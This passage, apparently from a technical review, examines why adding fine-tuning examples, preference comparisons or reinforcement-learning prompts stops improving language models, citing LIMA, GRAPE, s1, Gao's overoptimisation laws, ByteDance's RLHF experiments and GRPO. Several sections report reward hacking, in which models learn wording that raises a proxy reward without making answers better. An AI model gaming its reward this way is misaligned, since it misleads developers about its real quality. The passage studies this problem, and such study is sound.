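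These results are impressive for so little data, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size than they seem. The percentages include ties, so GPT-4 still won 57 per cent of the time. The commercial systems also had different base models, which may explain much of the difference in either direction. Only the Alpaca comparison kept the base model fixed, and there the two datasets differed in quality as well as size. The test may also have favoured LIMA a little. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the training and test prompts had been in close contact beforehand.

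Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the models' responses from 1 to 6. Using sixteen times as many examples did not raise the grades. Filtering for quality did help, and a model trained on 2,000 filtered answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than a model trained on an equally large set from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of prompts on Stack Exchange, though they concede that the two websites differ in other ways.

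The best evidence that variety matters comes from the conversation test in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment". The original 1,000 training examples each had only one question and one answer, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. The team added 30 example conversations and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Adding thousands more examples of a kind the set already had made no difference.

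Zhou and colleagues also found that validation loss does not reliably show whether a model is improving during fine-tuning. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its own answers got better. They therefore chose when to stop training by reading the model's answers to 50 prompts. A developer who relied on validation loss, as in pretraining, could conclude that the fine-tuning data had stopped helping long before it had.

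### Style levels off before accuracy

LIMA's raters judged which answer they liked better. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests that mark answers right or wrong instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a task, then tested them on that task. Accuracy followed a power law,

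P = aD^(1/b),

where P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. With 100 examples the formula gives

19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) = 19.47 × 1.82 ≈ 35.5 per cent.

The formula gives an accuracy of 48.0 per cent with 1,000 examples and 62.4 per cent with all 7,500. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35, so doubling accuracy takes about 200 times as many examples. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 12.5 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 7,500 adds 14.4. Accuracy therefore keeps rising, but each example in the second range adds only about a sixth as much on average as one in the first. The formula must fail eventually, because it predicts a perfect score at about 280,000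 examples and more than 100 per cent after that.

The returns vary a great deal between tasks. The fitted constants for the same model give these values:

| Task | Accuracy with 100 examples | With 1,000 | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 48% | 35% |
| Questions that take two steps of reasoning | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Programming | 33% | 36% | 10% |
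| Following instructions, trained on Conifer | 46% | 56% | 21% |
| Following instructions, trained on Dolly | 38% | 43% | 12% |

The last two rows use the same test, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints. Conifer's prompts contain many such constraints and Dolly's contain few, so extra Conifer examples help more. A developer who had only Dolly might conclude that fine-tuning had nearly stopped working, when the problem was the dataset.

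The curves are approximate because each is based on only a few dataset sizes. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave a score of 46.5 per cent on mathematics, close to the formula's 48 per cent. The score on the two-step questions was 36 per cent, compared with the formula's 28 per cent. The two-step test has only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of that difference.

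Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors, such as leaving out the required steps or the marker before the final answer, had largely levelled off after 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full set. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore describes format quite well, and a developer who checks only the format of answers will see improvement level off almost immediately.

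The choice of judge can reverse the result. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics model 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA model's answer in 84 per cent of cases and the mathematics model's in well under 1 per cent. The LIMA model wrote like a helpful chatbot, and GPT-4o evidently gave that style more weight than correctness. A model's preference score can therefore stop improving with further fine-tuning while its accuracy on the same task still rises.

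These results do not prove that fine-tuning created new reasoning ability. The models had to answer without worked examples in the prompt, and the base model might have done better with them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more reliably using an ability the model already had, as Raghavendra and colleagues allow. The results are stronger evidence against the advice to stop at a thousand examples than against the idea that most abilities come from pretraining.

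The results for larger models give that idea some support. With 100 mathematics examples, the fitted curve for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gives 53 per cent. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model reaches that level only after about 2,500 examples. More fine-tuning data can make up for a weaker base model, but here it took about 25 times as much.

### What an extra example changes

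The gradient on a single token helps explain saturation. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for that token is p − 1, so the size of the correction is 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.10 produces a correction of 0.90, and one with a probability of 0.99 produces a correction of only 0.01, ninety times smaller. Once a model reliably opens its answers well, further examples of good openings hardly change it.

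Near-duplicates reach this limit quickly. Suppose a developer adds 500 answers that all recommend putting an egg in water. The first few may raise the probability of that advice from 0.10 to 0.90. Each of the others changes the model in the same direction, at most a ninth as strongly as the first did, and teaches it nothing about any other question. This probably explains why more Stack Exchange answers did not help LIMA's smaller model, while 30 conversations greatly improved the larger one.

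Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that easy tokens also do harm because there are so many of them. In an answer with 1,000 routine tokens at a probability of 0.95 and 20 decisive ones at 0.20, for example, the corrections from the routine tokens add up to 50 and those from the decisive ones to only 16. These totals are only a rough guide, because corrections from different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. Shen and colleagues also claim that the average easy token has a larger gradient than the average hard one, which is hard to reconcile with the formula above if the model already predicts the easy tokens well. Their argument is more plausible as a claim about totals. It would mean that some apparent saturation comes from weighting every token equally, and that a developer could get more from the same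 examples by giving more weight to the decisive tokens.

Training on answers to which the model assigns low probability makes large changes to its weights, but these changes are not always useful. An answer from a different model may use unfamiliar wording and layout and a different method. Training pushes the model towards all of these at once, which may disturb what it learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested whether familiar answers work better. Their method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each prompt from different models, calculates how probable the base model finds each one, and keeps the most probable. In their first experiment they used about 80,000 prompts on mathematics, logic and programming, and filtered the new answers for correctness. They compared the selected answers with the dataset's original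 ones and with a random set three times as large. The average scores on nine measures of mathematics and programming were:

| Base model | Original answers | Three times as many answers | Most probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 20.3 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 45.1 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

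Tripling the data did not improve one base model and made the other three worse. But the larger set also included answers from other models, so the source of the answers changed along with their number. For all four base models, training only on answers from the largest model in the pool, which has 405 billion parameters, did worse than training on the most probable answers.

A second experiment more clearly separates the effect of quantity from that of source. Zhang and colleagues took 350,000 prompts from the public training data of two open models, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, and first trained on one randomly chosen answer to each. They then trained on all the available answers to the same prompts, about 1.03 million in total. Average scores rose by 1.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral, but fell by 1.3 for Qwen. When they added another half a million examples, all three models' scores fell.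 Training on only the most probable answer to each of the 350,000 prompts worked better than training on any of the larger sets.

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say it is widely observed that performance plateaus as synthetic fine-tuning sets grow, and they attribute this to distortion and falling diversity in the data. Their own results fit that description. But they trained nearly every model for one epoch at the same learning rate, so the larger sets might have helped more with better settings.

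Training examples can also be too familiar to the model. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers written by a fine-tuned version of the same model, and average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original data. They attribute this to a lack of variety. A related reason may be that a model learns little from answers it would have given anyway, because they require only small corrections. The best examples seem to be mostly familiar but still correct something.

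The largest set of fine-tuning experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets. Models tended to improve more when trained on datasets with lower perplexity under the base model. Perplexity predicted the gains better than the length of the examples or how closely their subject matter matched the test. With only ten datasets, it is hard to tell whether low perplexity caused the improvement or was only correlated with something else that did. The GRAPE experiments are better evidence of a cause because they changed only the answers to each prompt.

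Harada and colleagues also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 for three of the base models and found no consistent advantage for the larger sets. Differences in testing may explain why this seems to contradict the power laws that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. Raghavendra's team trained and tested each model on the same task, while Harada's team tested every model on a dozen benchmarks, most of which had little to do with any particular training set. Training on 19,000 more programming examples, for instance, need not improve a model's general knowledge.

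Harada and colleagues found evidence against LIMA's emphasis on careful selection by hand. When they compared datasets at the same size, about 1,000 examples each, LIMA's examples did not lead to substantially larger gains than random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, another general dataset. Alpaca's poor results in the original study may therefore have had less to do with the quality of its examples than Zhou and colleagues supposed. Another possibility is that benchmarks miss the qualities that human raters liked in LIMA's answers.

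If fine-tuning sets contain little that is new to a model, changing a small part of the network should often be enough. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), reports that training only a small fraction of the weights often matches or beats full fine-tuning on fewer than 100,000 examples, and that full fine-tuning becomes the better choice only at around a million. However, Harada and colleagues found that training all the weights still worked better for mathematics that requires a lot of reasoning. This fits Raghavendra's results, in which format needed very little training and reasoning needed more.

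### Small sets for long reasoning

Two studies from 2025 appear to show that a model can learn even reasoning from only about a thousand fine-tuning examples. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on long solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A model trained on all 59,000 questions solved 16, and one trained on a random 1,000 solved 11. In *LIMO*, Yixin Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800 carefully chosen solutions, and it solved more than half of the same problems.

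The choice of starting model explains much of the difference from the Llama curves. Both teams began with a version of Qwen 2.5 that had already been trained to follow instructions and was good at mathematics. The new examples mainly had to teach it to work for longer and check its steps before answering. On school problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still made many mistakes that it could learn to avoid. Counting examples also understates the amount of data in these sets, because a single solution can run to thousands of tokens. A competition with 30 problems is a coarse test, so a difference of one problem between training on 1,000 and 59,000 examples does not rule out a modest benefit from the larger set.

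### New facts and overtrained models

Facts differ from style and method because a model cannot learn about an event from pretraining text written before it happened. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when their Llama model's training text ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other asked for something that followed from it, such as the name of that artist's father.

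Researchers fine-tuned a base model on direct questions about news events, along with the answers. The model then answered 65 per cent of those same questions correctly, but only 37 per cent of indirect questions, which took two steps to answer. A model first trained on other two-step questions, then fine-tuned in the same way, scored 81 and 55 per cent. When the researchers put the news in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, this second model answered 71 per cent of the indirect questions. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, contrary to a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it does so poorly. Many of the remaining errors came from models inventing details about the events.

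In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on new facts affects a language model. They found that the model learned examples containing new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it gave more false answers to questions about its older knowledge. Such examples may train a model to state things it has no basis for, including in answers to other questions. Adding examples can therefore make a model less accurate even when every answer in them is true, and stopping early may be better than training until the model has learned them all.

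Further pretraining can also make fine-tuning less effective. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of an OLMo model with about a billion parameters. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 per cent lower on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They suggest that the weights become more sensitive as pretraining goes on, so an update of the same size destroys more of what the model has learned. This matters to developers who overtrain small models, but it is not clear how soon larger models would have the same problem. The longer run used well over 2,000 tokens per parameter, more than ten times Meta's ratio for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

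### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Many developers now use fine-tuning mainly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so the fine-tuning examples may not have to teach the task. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, examined what the examples still need to teach. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school mathematics problems whose solutions they had corrupted, for example by changing a number and carrying the mistake through to the answer. They tried 361 combinations of error type, position and proportion. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 43.6 per cent with correct solutions and an average of 13.8 per cent when all the solutions were corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60 per cent in both cases.

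They then replaced the solutions with three-line examples that showed only the layout of an answer. Each contained a single addition, and in some sets the sums were wrong. The results after reinforcement learning were:

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| 8 layout examples with wrong sums | 69.3% |
| 8 layout examples with correct sums | 60.9% |
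| Full set of correct solutions | 60.7% |

Wrong sums are very unlikely to train a model better than correct ones, so the gap between the two sets of eight probably reflects variation between training runs. The advantage of the layout examples over full solutions is more convincing, because nearly all the sets of correct or wrong sums, which ranged from 8 to 256 examples, beat all 361 sets of full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that a thoroughly fine-tuned model sticks to the methods in its examples and is less able to discover better ones. Feiyang Kang and colleagues also reported in 2026 that high scores after fine-tuning do not reliably lead to high scores after reinforcement learning.

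The experiment used one small model and one set of fairly easy problems, and its scoring gave extra weight to layout. The test accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker, so a correct solution without the marker got no credit. The percentages also count a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. With 32 attempts per problem, the model that had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning solved 80 per cent, and none of the others beat it by ten points or more. It could already solve most of the problems at least occasionally, and the layout examples mainly helped it do so within one or two attempts.

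## Experiments on the amount of preference data

When more fine-tuning examples stop helping, a developer can collect more preference comparisons instead. These may not help either, because the reward model may learn little from them, or it may get better at judging answers without the language model getting better at writing them. Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with the rater on comparisons kept out of training. They have to test the language model's answers to find out whether it has improved, which takes longer and costs more.

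### The first few thousand comparisons

Measuring the true quality of answers is expensive because it takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a design that Aouad and colleagues later adopted. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled as the preferred one. The researchers kept a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies were trained only on which answer was preferred, not on the gold scores.

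With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for every size, so larger models didn't need fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup, so 2,000 may not be a general minimum.

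A small dataset also means few training steps, so one experiment tested whether more steps alone would help. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. A developer who runs short of comparisons therefore probably can't make up for it by repeating them. Repetition helps much more in pretraining, perhaps because a page of text contains far more to learn than a single comparison.

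### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues then used the proxies to improve the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks one of n answers and the model itself stays the same. Both methods move the answers away from those of the starting model. The researchers measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

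Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly true quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the chosen answers are no better than random ones from the starting model. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

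A proxy might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, because the longer answers in its training data usually contained more. Training against it then lengthens answers past the point where the extra length helps. More comparisons reduced such errors in the proxy, which raised the peak in true quality and made the later decline smaller. Gao's team found no simple formula for this effect. Aouad and colleagues later derived the square-root-of-log curve.

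Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for the models' bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

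### Saturation in public datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how quickly returns diminish in four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing shares of each dataset. With HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the models needed only 10 to 25 per cent of the data, depending on the model, to reach 95 per cent of the accuracy that the full dataset gave. With the safety dataset SafeRLHF, they needed at least half of the data to reach that level, and each doubling of the data still raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 per cent.

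These curves look flatter than they are because guessing already gets half of all comparisons right. If training on the full dataset gave an accuracy of 70 per cent, a reward model that reached 95 per cent of that figure would have an accuracy of 66.5 per cent. Its improvement over guessing would be 16.5 percentage points instead of 20, a shortfall of more than a sixth.

Other developers have seen different rates of improvement. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite a study of summaries in which each doubling of the number of comparisons, up to 65,000, raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent. They also cite Meta's report that accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons when it developed Llama 2.

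More data helped less with comparisons unlike those in the training data. On RewardBench, a standard test with categories such as chat, safety and reasoning, larger samples often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. SafeRLHF gave the best results on safety at every sample size, and HH-RLHF gave the best on reasoning. A developer choosing between these datasets would gain more from picking the right one than from using all of its examples.

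### Datasets with millions of comparisons

Much larger collections appeared in 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained eight reward models on a curated set of 26 million. People checked a small part of the data by hand, and language models labelled much more, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. In the first stage, which covered about a million comparisons, the team looked for new examples similar to those that were difficult for the current reward model. They retrieved eight for each comparison the model got wrong, but only one for a comparison where it gave the right answer a probability of 0.9.

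The table compares one of the new reward models with the company's earlier model of the same size, which was trained on about 80,000 comparisons.

| Test | Earlier 8-billion model | New 8-billion model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 93.7 | 0.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a harder successor | 71.8 | 78.2 | 6.4 |
| Preferences of chatbot users (PPE) | 62.2 | 70.6 | 8.4 |
| Hard pairs from model evaluations (JudgeBench) | 62.9 | 73.4 | 10.5 |
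| Correct against incorrect answers (PPE) | 62.5 | 75.1 | 12.6 |
| Choosing the best of several answers (RMB) | 66.6 | 81.2 | 14.6 |
| Small errors and misleading style (RM-Bench) | 64.7 | 82.6 | 17.9 |

RewardBench shows little improvement because the earlier model was already close to the maximum score, so it is not evidence that reward models had stopped improving. The gains on other benchmarks do not all come from the amount of data. The new model also started from Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1, and its labels went through more checks. Liu and colleagues report that both scale and curation contributed. The models probably also had less to learn from than the figure of 26 million comparisons suggests. In the second stage, the team kept comparisons without relabelling them if the reward model was already confident about them, and such comparisons teach it little.

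In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the data source constant, which makes the effect of quantity easier to see. They turned votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange into 15 million comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons in a single pass and measured the loss on 12 test sets as the number of comparisons grew.

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
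|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a planted factual error in a well-written answer | Loss fell as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem | Loss fell on more of the tests for large models, with little or no improvement for small ones |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer a chatbot user preferred | No clear trend |

Wang and colleagues think style explains the missing trend in the subjective tests. Their models gave less weight to length and presentation when trained on more votes, while some of the people and AI judges behind those tests favour long, elaborate answers. The Skywork models, by contrast, improved at predicting chatbot users' preferences. Their training data came from more than 40 public sources, which probably reflect those users' tastes better than Stack Exchange votes do. If so, a flat curve on a subjective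 test may mean that the training comparisons come from people whose tastes differ from those the test measures, in which case more data from the same source would not help.

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. The drop occurred in one training run, so it may not be typical, but a team that stopped at 10 million comparisons would not have seen it.

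### Whether the language model improves too

Better reward models seem to lead to better language models. When Wang and colleagues used WorldPM as the starting point for the reward model in Alibaba's RLHF training, scores on the company's internal tests rose by 4 to 8 per cent. Once the reward model is fixed, a developer can add data only by training the language model on more prompts or sampling more answers to each prompt, neither of which adds new human judgements.

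Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tried both. They trained more than 20 models, mostly from a fine-tuned GLM model with 9 billion parameters, and collected over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly early in training and then hardly changed, although the reward kept climbing. Having the model write more answers to each prompt helped mainly up to four. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Afterwards it averaged:

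| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model with four answers per prompt therefore worked better than the smaller one with 16, but the benefit was limited to reasoning. On a test of general chat in Chinese, models trained with the smaller reward model did better, and 16 answers per prompt gave clearly worse results than fewer.

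Larger language models gained less from the same training. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 per cent for a language model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 per cent for one with 200 billion. A stronger model starts with fewer mistakes to correct, which may explain some of the difference. Gains also shrank as language models grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so having a reward model smaller than the model it judged can't be the only cause. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

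Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added 5 million new prompts to their original million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 overall whether it was trained on the original prompts or all 6 million. In the run with 6 million prompts, the score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

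To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning problems the reference was the correct answer, and for other prompts it was the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. About 90 per cent of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, which suggested that the model's answers were usually better than the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found many of the highest-scoring ones were worse than the references. The model had learned patterns of wording that raised its score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking.

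The ByteDance team responded by adding only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest rewards, on which the model had not yet found such tricks. Performance matched that of the run on the original prompts alone for 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the original run levelled off. But when they raised the share of new prompts to 20 and then 50 per cent, performance fell. They conclude that good prompts are scarce and that collecting more prompts does not guarantee improvement.

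This result is weaker evidence about the effect of quantity than it seems. The team selected prompts in order of reward, so going from 10 to 50 per cent added prompts that they already considered easier to exploit. Prompt quality therefore fell as the number of prompts rose, and only a comparison of random samples could separate the two effects. The first experiment is better evidence about quantity because it used all the new prompts and found no gain.

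### Why old comparisons lose value

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons about everyday questions, such as how to tell whether an egg is fresh, and in 95,000 of them one answer is rambling or wrong. The model soon learns to avoid both faults. It then has to choose between short, correct answers, and only the other 5,000 comparisons bear directly on that choice. The rest show the faults of answers that the model no longer gives. The model may also have picked up new habits, such as praising every question before answering it, that no rater has judged.

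A developer can deal with this by sampling new answers from the current model during training, having people compare them, or both. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that training on answers sampled from the current model gave clearly better results than training on a fixed set. The range and quality of the fixed answers could not convincingly explain the gap, and larger models did not close it. Models trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good answers. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues also reported in 2024 that training on answers sampled from the current model works better.

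Training on new answers does not by itself prevent saturation. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, gains levelled off even though the model always trained on its own latest answers. The reward model that scored those answers stayed fixed and had learned from older ones, so its scores could become unreliable as the language model changed.

There is some evidence that fresh comparisons help. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons, one with answers only from early models and the other with answers from later, improved models as well. They then used each reward model to train a language model. Crowd workers clearly preferred the language model trained with the newer mixture. This advantage may come partly from the higher quality of the later answers, and not only from their resemblance to the current model's answers.

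Gao and colleagues calculated how much a developer might gain by replacing the reward model regularly. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain in true quality is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the training into two rounds raises the gain by 69 per cent at the distance where a single round would peak. Two rounds that each go that full distance would double the single-round gain. Fresh comparisons would then help far more than adding more of the old ones, whose benefit grows slowly.

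The calculation is optimistic because it assumes every round starts with as much room for improvement as the first. The ByteDance team found that a model's answers become more alike during RLHF, and considered this a limit that repeated rounds of feedback would not remove. Less variety leaves less to gain in each round, as in the bound from Aouad and colleagues. If every answer to the egg question is nearly the same, a rater won't find an excellent one, even if the answers are recent. Fresh comparisons can restore some of the gains, but the experiments by Tang's and Bai's teams do not show how many rounds would keep helping.

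### Explanations for the plateau

True quality peaked and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though the gold labels were perfectly consistent, so the fall did not come from noisy labels of the kind that disagreement among raters often produces. They also explain why random noise alone should not cause a fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the score. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality then rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but it keeps rising.

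Shen, Sharma and Qin tested the effect of noise by reversing 30 per cent of the labels in their four datasets. The reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their original accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin call this robust, which fits the upper end of the range better than the lower. A reward model that was originally right 70 per cent of the time would be right only 55 per cent of the time if it kept 79 per cent of its accuracy, which is close to guessing. The reward models also became less confident, and their predictions moved towards even odds. However, the reversed labels were random errors, so the experiment cannot rule out a limit caused by tastes or mistakes that most raters share.

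Weak optimisation explains part of the plateau in the language model. Hou and colleagues found that using the reward model to choose the best of several answers improved results much more than using it for reinforcement learning. The ByteDance team found that a model after RLHF was only about as good as the best of five answers from the model before it. In both cases the reward model could identify better answers than the language model produced on its first attempt after training. Hou's team tried a second training algorithm, but it changed the average scores by no more than 0.3 points. Better optimisation would not remove the diminishing returns, though. Aouad and colleagues found them even when they stopped optimising at the point of highest true quality.

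The evidence on narrow prompts is mixed. More varied prompts clearly help reward models. Hou and colleagues trained some on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, with each solution labelled as correct or incorrect. For a given number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions to each question, so 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each are a better choice than 1,375 questions with 40 each. But varied prompts need not cover many subjects. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 800,000 comparisons from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum alone learned general human preferences about as well as one trained on the same number from the whole site. And 5 million extra prompts on many subjects did not improve the language model at ByteDance while the reward model remained easy to fool.

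Errors in the reward model are the best-supported explanation. They account for the growing gap between reward and true quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and for the bad answers with high scores at ByteDance. The ByteDance team also used three kinds of reward, and how long the model kept improving depended on how reliable the reward was:

| How the answer was scored | When improvement stopped |
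|---|---|
| Reward model comparing it with the best of several sampled answers | After about 2,100 steps |
| Reward model comparing it with a known correct answer | After about 2,800 steps |
| Program checking whether it was correct | Still improving at the end of training |

The three kinds of reward applied to different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. For instance, a model may have more room to improve on programming problems than on requests for poems.

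## Experiments on reinforcement learning with a fixed set of checkable problems

Checkable rewards avoid the main difficulties of preference data, because the model trains on its own latest attempts and nobody has to label them. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 8,192 attempts at every training step, 16 for each of 512 mathematics problems. A person who spent a minute on each attempt would need 137 hours to label one step. To avoid reward hacking, Yu and colleagues tested the answers for correctness instead of using a reward model.

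A fixed set of problems can stop being useful even though a model can write as many new attempts as the developer can pay for. Yu's team had 17,000 problems, so their model could see each one about every 33 steps. As a model improves, it solves more of the problems on every attempt, and it learns nothing from those because their scores are certain in advance.

### Groups without a training signal

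Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem to determine whether the attempt was better than expected. An earlier algorithm instead trains a second network to predict the model's reward.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 23 and the model writes a group of eight attempts. A program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 391 and 0 to the rest. The advantage of attempt i is then

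Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update raises the probability of the tokens in correct attempts and lowers it for those in wrong attempts, in proportion to the advantage. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a large effect on the update.

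If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then leaves the model unchanged, and the same happens if all eight are wrong. For a model that solves the problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G independent attempts is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | almost 0% |
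| 0.8 or 0.2 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% |

With 512 problems per step and groups of eight attempts, a model that solves each problem half the time gets about 508 useful groups. At a pass rate of 95 per cent it gets 172, and at 99 per cent only 40, although generating the attempts takes about the same computing power. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that the share of problems on which every attempt was right kept rising during training.

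### Replacing problems that no longer help

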